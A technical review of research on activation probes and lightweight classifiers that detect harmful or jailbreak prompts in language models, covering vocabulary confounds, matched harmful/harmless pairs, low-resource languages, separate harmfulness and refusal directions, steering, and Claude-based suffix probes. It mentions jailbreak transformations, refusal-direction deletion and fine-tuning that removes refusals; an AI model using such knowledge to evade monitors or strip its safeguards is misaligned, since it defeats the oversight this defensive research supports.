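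One study computed mean-difference directions at layer 15 between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, using 39 publicly released training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the random starting point. When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts rose unevenly over training and were high in the final models. Much of the early score therefore came from shared vocabulary, while the later models' directions still separated the prompts after rewording.

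The post also used the cleaned prompts of Wang and colleagues, but it measured how well a direction ranked the harmful originals above their cleaned versions rather than counting errors at a threshold. AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7 at the start of training and increased during training. A probe can thus flag most cleaned prompts and still score them below the originals. Individual words could still explain this ranking, since the prompts differ in words such as "bomb" and "bread" whichever measure is used. In a separate comparison, a direction for true and false statements started much lower and improved gradually, so not every label and dataset gives high scores near initialization.

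Better-documented work supports the general point that probes can succeed on untrained networks, though it doesn't confirm the numbers for harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which brain-scan software found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It reports that a probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. It recommends also running every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and counting a result as a finding only to the extent that it exceeds the copy's. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

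How much of a feature's score survives in an untrained network varies with the task. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for single-concept features in three model architectures. Scores were 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones. The paper attributes the amount by which the random-weight scores exceed 0.5 to similarities between token vectors that pass through the random layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a smaller gap for features from sparse autoencoders. Their interpretability scores were similar with trained and random weights, but fell close to chance when the researchers replaced a trained model's token vectors with new random noise at each use. In that experiment, the scores depended more on which tokens appeared than on what the layers had learned.

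### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models is the most direct counter-evidence to Wang and colleagues. Directions trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, with final punctuation removed, also separated the harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from safe ones. Average AUROC was 0.96 when the safe prompts came from Alpaca and about 0.98 when they came from XSTest. AUROC measures ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues measured decisions at a fixed threshold. The two studies also used different harmful training data, layers and pooling. Their results are therefore compatible, but Llorente-Saguer's show that linear probes do not always transfer poorly.

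XSTest's safe prompts are still short, everyday questions, so a probe could tell them from HarmBench by topic or style. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tried to prevent this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for help with something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analyzing malware during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled each one by hand.

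Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference method to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The harmful request still scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, but some harmful requests scored lower than harmless requests from other pairs.

A probe can score each harmful request above its harmless partner even when no single threshold separates the two groups. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about tax fraud score 6 and 5. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful tax request also flags the harmless malware request. In Schwarz's test, thresholds set on the original data caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The same thresholds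 flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a low false positive rate on one set of hard negatives did not carry over to another.

The type of error depended on the classifier. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same activations, with thresholds set by the same rule. These classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Researchers working from the same activations may therefore find mostly missed harm with one classifier and mostly false alarms with another.

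Scores for word-count classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts fell more than the activation probes' scores did, from 0.976 and 0.987 on ordinary data to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to chance. The activations therefore carried some information about the requested action that these word counts missed. The probes' advantage depends on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, it was 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 on another benchmark.

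Training on matched pairs raised the probes' AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. Word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.95, so the probes' scores don't prove that they can learn the distinction. The generated pairs evidently contain their own regularities, perhaps typical phrases for legitimate work, which a classifier can learn. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with a different use of probes, argues that the proper control is the strongest classifier built from surface differences. By that standard, the pairs are good evidence about how probes transfer from ordinary training data, but much weaker evidence about what a probe learns when trained on the pairs themselves.

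Broader training data may solve part of this problem. Schwarz also fitted probes on 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. One method, which corrects the mean-difference direction for within-class variation, reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With thresholds set on separate data, this and a related method flagged 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The pooling and prompt format changed along with the training data, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. On the other sets of pairs, the two methods flagged only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests.

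### Hard negatives move the best layer

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the choice of harmless prompts changes which layer scores best in a sweep across layers. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. The easy condition compared 200 AdvBench prompts with 250 Alpaca instructions. The hard condition used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain similar words. (The paper once describes the 200 prompts as safe, apparently by mistake.) A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

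Balani and Panda trained a logistic regression probe on the last prompt token at every layer and picked the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC in English. In the Qwen model, the best layer moved from layer 13 of 28 with easy negatives to layer 23 with hard ones. In the Aya model, it moved from layer 3 of 32 to layer 20. They suggest that detecting a semantic distinction takes more computation than detecting a surface cue.

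The shift supports that idea, but the exact layers are less informative than they appear. English AUROC in the easy condition was 1.000 in both models, so several layers, including later ones, may have tied or nearly tied. It is safer to conclude that AUROC on an easy test set can reach its maximum as early as layer 3, and a sweep then cannot show whether later layers are better.

In English, the hard negatives barely lowered the best score. The large differences appeared when Balani and Panda translated all the prompts into nine languages and applied the English probe without retraining it. The table gives AUROC for English and five of those languages.

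| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English probe seems to work in almost every language when the negatives are easy, but its performance falls nearly to chance in Amharic when they are hard. In the Qwen model, the average loss was 0.017 for languages with abundant training text, 0.042 for a middle group and 0.276 for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic.

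Poor machine translation could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, but in Qwen their losses were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. The way the models split text into tokens is another possible explanation. Qwen uses about 8 tokens in Telugu for each English word and about 1 in Mandarin. But languages with little training text also tend to be split into more tokens, and nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token splitting from that of scarce training text.

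Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages, but their experiment does not fully establish this because they trained their probe only on English prompts. A probe trained on Amharic might still read the label along a different direction. The test prompts are also translations of the prompts used to train the probe, so the good scores, such as the one for French, may partly show that the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

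### Asking the model to classify the request

Models answer safety questions far better than the probes of Wang and colleagues do, so making a model consider such a question before the probe reads its activations might help. Cunningham and colleagues appended a safety question in their work on Claude. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin of the company Zenity tested which part of the added text helps, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

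One study used 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) and ordinary chat, with up to 2,000 prompts from each. For each benchmark, the researchers trained a linear probe on the others and tested it on that one. Nine of the benchmarks contain malicious prompts, which they compared with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The probe read the last token of the added text. The paper says the probe was placed about two thirds of the way through the model, but it lists layer 31 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

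The added texts were similar in length but gave different instructions. One told the model only to read the message carefully. Another told it to begin its reply by classifying the input as A or B, without explaining the letters. The "intent" version called for the same kind of reply, but with the labels "malicious" and "benign". Each cell below gives the average change from a probe without added text, first in AUROC and then in the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, both in percentage points.

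| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels worked about as well for ranking as the meaningful ones, so the gain seems to come from the request to classify. At the strict threshold, the meaningful labels did better than the meaningless ones, by about 28 points in Llama and 7 in Gemma. The Qwen probe was already accurate without added text and gained little. Across all models and malicious benchmarks, the intent version raised AUROC in 22 of 27 cases.

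In Gemma, the classification instruction seems to help by making the mean-difference directions for separate attack datasets more alike. Without added text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18, so a direction learned from some attacks fitted others poorly. With the instruction, the average cosine rose to 0.90, and the AUROC on a source held out when computing the direction rose from 0.74 to about 0.93. In Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without added text, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96, so this explains only part of the gain in Llama's trained probe.

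David and Fomin do not claim that their probes read harm itself. The A-or-B instruction contains no words about attacks, so the probe's result with it can't depend on such words in the instruction, but the probe may still use wording in the request. With broader training data that excluded HarmBench, adding the intent instruction raised the Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC on HarmBench from 0.809 to 0.911. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of HarmBench prompts caught rose from 24% to 45%, so the probe still missed more than half.

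## Harmfulness and refusal read at two token positions

A probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts may detect whether the model is about to refuse, rather than harm or wording. If a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful prompts and 4 of 200 harmless ones, the labels "harmful" and "will refuse" differ on only 14 of the 400 prompts. A probe that perfectly predicts refusal would therefore have 96.5% accuracy as a harmfulness probe. It would still be useless as a monitor, because it would miss all 10 harmful prompts that the model answers.

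Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful prompts that models accepted and harmless prompts that models refused. They found that activations mostly reflect harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and mostly refusal a few tokens later.

### Two positions in one prompt

Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. For the request "How can I kill a Python process?", the *last instruction token* is the question mark, and the *last template token* is the final marker before the reply. Both positions can attend to the whole request. The template tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between requests at the last template token must come through attention.

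Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because models may stop refusing a harmful prompt when the template tokens after it are missing. This suggests that models sometimes form the refusal at those tokens.

They collected plain instructions without any jailbreak wording and sorted them into four groups, by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups that the model handled correctly, refused harmful and accepted harmless instructions, defined two clusters of activations at each layer. The researchers then checked which cluster the mishandled instructions were closer to. One of their measures is a difference of cosines,

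s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₀),

where c₁ is the center of the refused harmful cluster and c₀ the center of the accepted harmless one. A positive s means that the activation h is closer to the refused harmful cluster.

| Mishandled instructions | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
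| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations thus group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's behavior at the last template token. A forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds results for neighboring tokens, with s averaged over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both mishandled groups fell on the side matching their harmfulness in every model tested.

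Trigger words alone would not easily explain this pattern. Models often refuse harmless instructions because they sound harmful, yet the refused harmless instructions were closer to the harmless cluster. The groups may still differ in other features of their wording. Zhao and colleagues also note that activations at the last template token might not group by refusal. If the model misjudged the harmfulness of the instructions it mishandled, grouping by its judgment of harm could look the same as grouping by refusal. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to interventions.

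### Directions as differences of means

Both directions come from the mean-difference method that several of the layer sweeps used for probes. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write it for layer ℓ and token position t as

v(ℓ, t) = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|,

where m₁ is the mean activation over harmful prompts at that layer and position, and m₀ the mean over harmless prompts. Dividing by the length makes v a unit vector. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat. At the last instruction token the formula gives the *harmfulness direction*, and at a template token after the instruction it gives the *refusal direction*.

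This recipe uses the same prompts and labels for both directions and changes only the token position. The name "refusal direction" is therefore based on the effects of changing activations along it. According to Chua and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting this direction stops models from refusing harmful prompts, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

Adding a direction to the activations while the model runs is called *steering*:

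h′ = h + α·v,

where α sets the strength. Take a toy activation with two entries, h = (2, 1), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection h·v is 2. Steering with α = 5 gives h′ = (5, 5), whose projection on v is 7. The projection on the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 both before and after. Steering along one direction therefore leaves a perpendicular one unchanged at that layer, although later layers can still convert one signal into the other.

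Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chua and colleagues found that the angle depends on depth. The directions differed most in layers 20 to 28 and were most alike around layer 12 of 32, where a probe would have trouble separating harmfulness from refusal by direction alone.

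A low cosine does not prove that two directions represent different concepts, since changing only the pooling method produced a large angle between Llorente-Saguer's harm directions. Chua and colleagues check this better by computing a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 reply tokens. Their reply-based refusal direction is the mean activation for refusals minus the mean for harmful answers to the same prompts, so the harmfulness of the request can't account for it. The harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful answers minus the mean for harmless ones.

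At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the two token positions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four directions were entangled. So in the late layers, the directions depend on the concept, not just the token position. Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 for its clear separation, which makes it a favorable example, but they found the same structure in five model families.

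### Steering the answer to a question about harm

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on harmless instructions. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made all three models refuse. This test therefore does not distinguish the two directions, and the harmfulness direction could be another refusal direction.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers devised a *reply inversion task*, in which a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. They rewrote each instruction as something the user wants to do and appended "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". Without steering, the model answers "No" for making a cake and "Certainly" for making a bomb. The table shows the typical effect of steering on each answer.

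| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary prompts and "Certainly" in this task, where a harmful request calls for that answer. A direction that only made particular words more likely would be unlikely to do both, but a change in the model's assessment of the request would explain both results.

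In the bomb example, the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb is harmless. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer would stay "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal without changing the assessment of harm.

But "No" is an answer to the question in this task, whereas a refusal would decline to answer it. The experiment therefore shows that the refusal direction makes negative replies more likely, but it is weaker evidence about how the model comes to refuse a request. Steering can also push activations outside their normal range, so a direction that changes an answer may not be the one the model ordinarily uses to produce it.

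The summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness detector may therefore need training examples from every category it should cover. Good transfer between categories doesn't prove that a probe detects harmfulness, since a refusal probe might transfer even better.

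### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters to build a detector called *Latent Guard*, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. The test cases were jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against the guarded model, harmful instructions it had accepted, and harmless ones it had refused. A monitor is most useful in such cases, because the model's own decision to accept or refuse was wrong. They describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard and in some cases better. The largest reported gap is on harmful requests phrased persuasively. Latent Guard with Qwen2 classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

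Latent Guard still missed a quarter of these requests. The detectors also used different decision rules, and a lower threshold might have let Llama Guard catch more requests but also produce more false positives. The refused harmless instructions, which Zhao and colleagues count among Latent Guard's strengths, test for false positives on difficult cases but give little indication of the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

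Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusals but barely changed where harmful instructions fell relative to the clusters. A detector at the last instruction token could therefore keep working after fine-tuning has removed the refusals.

A representation can survive fine-tuning without representing harm. If the clusters partly reflect the wording of the requests, they should be just as stable, since fine-tuning does not change the words. The steering results are better evidence that more than wording is involved. The exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, suggests that some of the relevant structure exists before a model learns to refuse. Steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had modest effects, while directions from checkpoints after pretraining had much larger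 ones.

### Combining several depths

Latent Guard is one response to the gap between recognizing harm and refusing. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe at every layer to read the last token of the input. Each probe was a neural network with 100 hidden units, so it could fit more complicated boundaries than a linear probe.

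Probe accuracy was as high as 99% in intermediate layers, even when the model then complied. AUROC was often above 0.9 between about 50% and 70% of the model's depth. When Liu and colleagues reworded harmful prompts to disguise their purpose, the models' refusals fell by 41%, while the performance of mid-layer probes fell by only 6%. They infer that later layers override a safety signal carried by earlier layers. The fall in refusals shows that the signal did not control the reply, but not which layers were responsible.

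The 99% figure depends on unusually easy training data. The harmful examples were 1,000 texts that a program had generated from explicit web images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences that a language model had written about the warmth and comfort of home life. A probe could separate these by sexual content alone. In Qwen3-4B, detection was poor at the embedding, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text, but already strong after the first layer. This early jump suggests the task required little more than detecting certain words.

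No single layer handled every rewording well. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a reassuring phrase placed before the text hurt detection mainly in deep layers, while one placed after it hurt detection mainly in middle layers. Liu and colleagues therefore built *Sentinel*, a detector that uses several layers. They rank the layers by AUROC and consider them in order, adding a layer only if its pattern of scores across the rewordings differs enough from those of the layers already chosen. A small classifier then takes the activations of all the chosen layers as input.

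The table shows the chosen layers, the average accuracy on four datasets, and the results on one of them, a mixed collection called Labelled. The last column is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Layers combined | Average accuracy | AUROC on Labelled | Harmless Labelled texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19, 21 | 93.3% | 0.723 | 96% |
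| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 | 90.5% | 0.751 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 | 91.4% | 0.601 | About 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 | 93.7% | 0.714 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 | 92.8% | 0.756 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 | 93.7% | 0.783 | 96% |

Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 58.3% on the same four datasets. But all except Labelled consist of prompts for image generators, which are close to Sentinel's training data and far from the chat requests Llama Guard was built for. Sentinel's accuracy on Labelled was about 84%, roughly what a detector would get by flagging every text, since about 84% of the texts are harmful. Sentinel did flag nearly all the texts. For four of the six models, asking the model to rate the text's safety gave a higher AUROC on Labelled than Sentinel did.

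Labelled is another detector that failed on unfamiliar data, even though it combines layers at different depths. Sentinel reached 91.2% accuracy on a benchmark of prompt injections and jailbreaks, against 71.8% for the best of three other detectors that use a model's internals. This supports combining layers to handle disguised prompts, but the other detectors also differ in method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

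### Depth profiles depend on the token and the label

For the same model and prompts, a layer sweep at the last instruction token can give a different curve from one at the last template token. "Last token" can mean either position, depending on whether the researcher applied the chat template. Moving the probe by a few tokens can change the result more than moving it by a few layers. When Liu and colleagues replaced their chosen layers with a less suitable set, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.3%. When they averaged over all tokens instead of reading the last one, accuracy on one dataset fell by about 60 percentage points, to 33.2%.

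The label a probe is trained on matters as much as the token position it reads. Refusal can often be predicted from early layers, so assigning harmfulness to early layers and refusal to late ones is too simple. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) predicted models' own refusals with an F1 score above 80% from as little as the first 20% of the layers. This may be because refusal coincides with harmfulness or with telltale wording on most prompts. Determining which label a probe follows at a given depth requires prompts on which the two labels disagree.

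Harmfulness may still be decodable at token positions where refusal dominates. Zhao and colleagues measured which cluster an activation is closer to, so their result depends on the largest differences between activations. A trained probe can instead use a smaller difference that matches its labels. This could explain why Liu and colleagues' probes kept working at the last token of the input while refusals declined. But training does little to favor the harmfulness signal over refusal if the prompts include few harmful requests that the model accepted or harmless ones that it refused.

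Developers can train a monitor to separate harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the guarded model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, all labeled by harmfulness. They should report accuracy on these two groups separately, because a few dozen such prompts barely affect the average over thousands of ordinary ones. Appending a question about harm, as Cunningham and colleagues did, may also help. The model's next word must then be a judgment of the request, so the activation at the end of the question should reflect harmfulness more than a coming refusal.

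## Linear probes, one retrained layer and full retraining compared on Claude models

The experiments on open models mostly compare probes with other probes. A developer building a monitor also needs to know how much detection improves when one layer, several layers or the whole model is retrained. Cunningham and colleagues tested all of these on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using the same training and test prompts for each.

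They wanted a defense that needed less compute than the one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which used separate fine-tuned language models to screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. A detector that reuses the guarded model's activations could avoid most of this added compute.

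Cunningham and colleagues studied only detectors that read the prompt, so their results don't cover harm that becomes visible only in the reply. A prompt detector can share computation with the model it guards because both read the same text. Prompts also make up the vast majority of the tokens that model processes.

### Synthetic training prompts and red-team test prompts

The training set contained about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models generated all of them from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The researchers then varied the prompts with *transformations*, which translate a request, encode it in a cipher, wrap it in a jailbreak template or add the opening words of a reply. The restricted content included attempts to teach the model a new cipher,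 so a detector could learn to flag some prompts for concealment rather than for their subject.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions altered by transformations, some of which did not occur in training. Another 2,500 came from red-teaming organized by Sharma and colleagues, in which 405 invited participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden questions. From this red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues used the inputs that led the guarded model to give a response that the classifier on its outputs labeled harmful. The red-teaming prompts are probably the harder test of generalization, since people wrote them with a strong incentive to succeed.

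All the harmful prompts concern biological weapons. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a benchmark that has many hard negatives but does not focus on weapons of mass destruction. A detector could therefore do well on that part of the test set by recognizing dangerous biology as a topic. Schwarz's matched pairs, in which harmful and harmless requests share a topic, would be a stricter test.

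### Three linear probes with different pooling

All three probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. They differ in how they get from many activations to one score. The *mean probe* averages the activations of the T tokens and classifies the average:

score = sigmoid(w·m + b), where m = (1/T) · [h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)].

Because w·m is linear in the activations, the number inside the sigmoid is the average of z(t) = w·h(t) + b over all tokens. A probe trained on averages therefore also gives a value for each token, without further training. The *moving-average probe* keeps the mean probe's weights, turns each z(t) into a score s(t) = sigmoid(z(t)), and takes the maximum of the moving average EMA(t) = 0.5·s(t) + 0.5·EMA(t−1). Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 because it had worked best in preliminary experiments.

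Suppose a prompt of 2,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, with z = 4 inside the passage and z = −4 everywhere else. The mean of z is

(1,980 × (−4) + 20 × 4) / 2,000 = −3.92,

which gives a score of 0.019. An entirely harmless prompt with z = −4 throughout scores 0.018, so the mean probe can hardly tell the two apart. In a prompt of only 40 tokens, the same passage would raise the mean to 0 and the score to 0.5. The moving average, by contrast, rises within a few tokens and reaches the same peak in both prompts:

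| Harmful tokens read so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Averages over many tokens vary much less than individual activations, so weights that suit averages can produce extreme values of z when applied to single tokens. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a stronger penalty for these probes (10,000) than for probes on the last token (100).

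Taking a maximum also causes more false alarms on long inputs, because a long harmless text has more chances for an accidental peak. If one in 1,000 harmless passages of 1,000 tokens crosses the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt with 100 such passages has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms when detecting requests for cyberattacks. On very long prompts, their mean probe missed 99.1% of attacks, while their moving-average probe missed 1.7%. But the moving-average probe also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

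The *suffix probe* computes sigmoid(w·h(T′) + b) from a single activation, where T′ is the last token of a text that the researchers append to the prompt. In this text, they ask the model to check the dialogue for information that enables biological harm, warn that such content may be hidden in fiction or behind code words, and tell the model not to be overzealous. The text ends mid-sentence with "The dialog was", so the natural next word is "harmful" or "not". To predict that word, the model has to gather the relevant evidence at the last token, where the probe can read it.

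Cunningham and colleagues based this design on earlier work at Anthropic, which suggested that probes do better when they always read the same token position. That work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, also trained probes to detect prompts about biological weapons. Taking the maximum over tokens worked best on synthetic test prompts, but reading the last token worked best on prompts that people had written. A developer who uses synthetic data to choose between these methods may therefore choose the wrong one for real users.

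Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested whether adding a question after a text improves probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used the probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers and positive sentiment. The question helped most when training examples were scarce, and adding a second instruction before the text gave little further improvement. Averaging activations over tokens worked substantially worse than using only those of the last token.

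### A classifier that branches off the guarded model

Cunningham and colleagues retrained a copy of the guarded model's last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers to recognize misuse. Training the guarded model itself would have avoided the need for a second network, but they decided against it because it could affect the model's other abilities, would make the safeguard harder to update, and would complicate an already complex training process.

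The copied layers read the same appended text as the suffix probe and learn to complete it with "harmful" or "not". The one-layer classifier is therefore similar to the suffix probe, but far more flexible. In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, a standard transformer layer has about 200 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a probe. The layer also contains an attention step, so it can learn to move more evidence to the last token from any earlier token, while the suffix probe can use only the evidence that the frozen layers have already moved there.

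The appended text also accounts for much of the added compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the suffix probe adds about 3% to the guarded model's compute and the one-layer classifier 4.25%. If the text takes the same compute in both cases, the retrained layer itself adds only 1.25%. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the architecture, and the appended text's share depends on the length of users' prompts. Still, the exact values do not change the conclusion that one layer takes much less compute than a separate classifier of similar quality.

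Early probing experiments were part of the reason for starting from the final layer. Linear probes performed consistently well up to that layer, which suggested that the activations entering it still contained the information a detector would need. This agrees with the flat curves in many of the sweeps on open models.

How fast to train is a delicate question when the number of trained layers varies. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. With few trainable layers, each weight has to move further to change the output by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues found in small experiments that the best learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of trained layers, so for k of L layers they used

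learning rate(k) = learning rate(L) · L/k.

Training the last 10% of the layers used ten times the learning rate of full training. With the same learning rate for all runs, the classifiers with few trained layers might have learned too little, which would have biased the comparison toward those with many. The researchers chose a small batch size of 32 prompts because it made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Every run went through the training set once, in about 2,200 steps.

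For comparison, the researchers fully fine-tuned classifiers from the large model and from four smaller models in the same family. Running the smaller models takes about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as running the large one. They also tested the large model without classifier training, by appending the question and reading off the probability of the answer "harmful".

### Measuring detection at low false positive rates

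False positive rates between 0.001 and 0.01 take up less than 1% of the horizontal axis in an ordinary ROC plot, so they hardly affect the AUROC. If the true positive rate is instead measured at a single low false positive rate, such as 0.001, then 5,000 harmless prompts allow only five false positives, and a few unusual prompts can shift the threshold and the result considerably.

*Log-space AUROC* is a compromise between the two. Cunningham and colleagues plot the true positive rate against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, and measure the area under the curve. If the area is scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, the formula is

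log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) · ∫ TPR(x) / x dx, from x = 0.001 to x = 0.1,

where TPR(x) is the true positive rate at false positive rate x. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 now counts exactly as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1.

A detector that guesses at random has TPR(x) = x, so its log-space AUROC is 0.099/4.605, or about 0.02, while its ordinary AUROC is 0.5. The hypothetical detectors A and B from the background section both have an ordinary AUROC of 0.9, but their log-space AUROCs are 0.80 and 0, respectively.

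### One layer performs like a model at a quarter of the cost

Cunningham and colleagues plot the scores and describe the ranking in words. Each trained classifier's score is the average of three runs, with the training prompts in a different order each time.

| Detector | Cost relative to the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% model |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
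| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% model |
| Last 2 to 16 layers retrained | Grows with the number of layers | Slightly below full retraining, with no clear trend |
| Whole model retrained | 100% | Highest |

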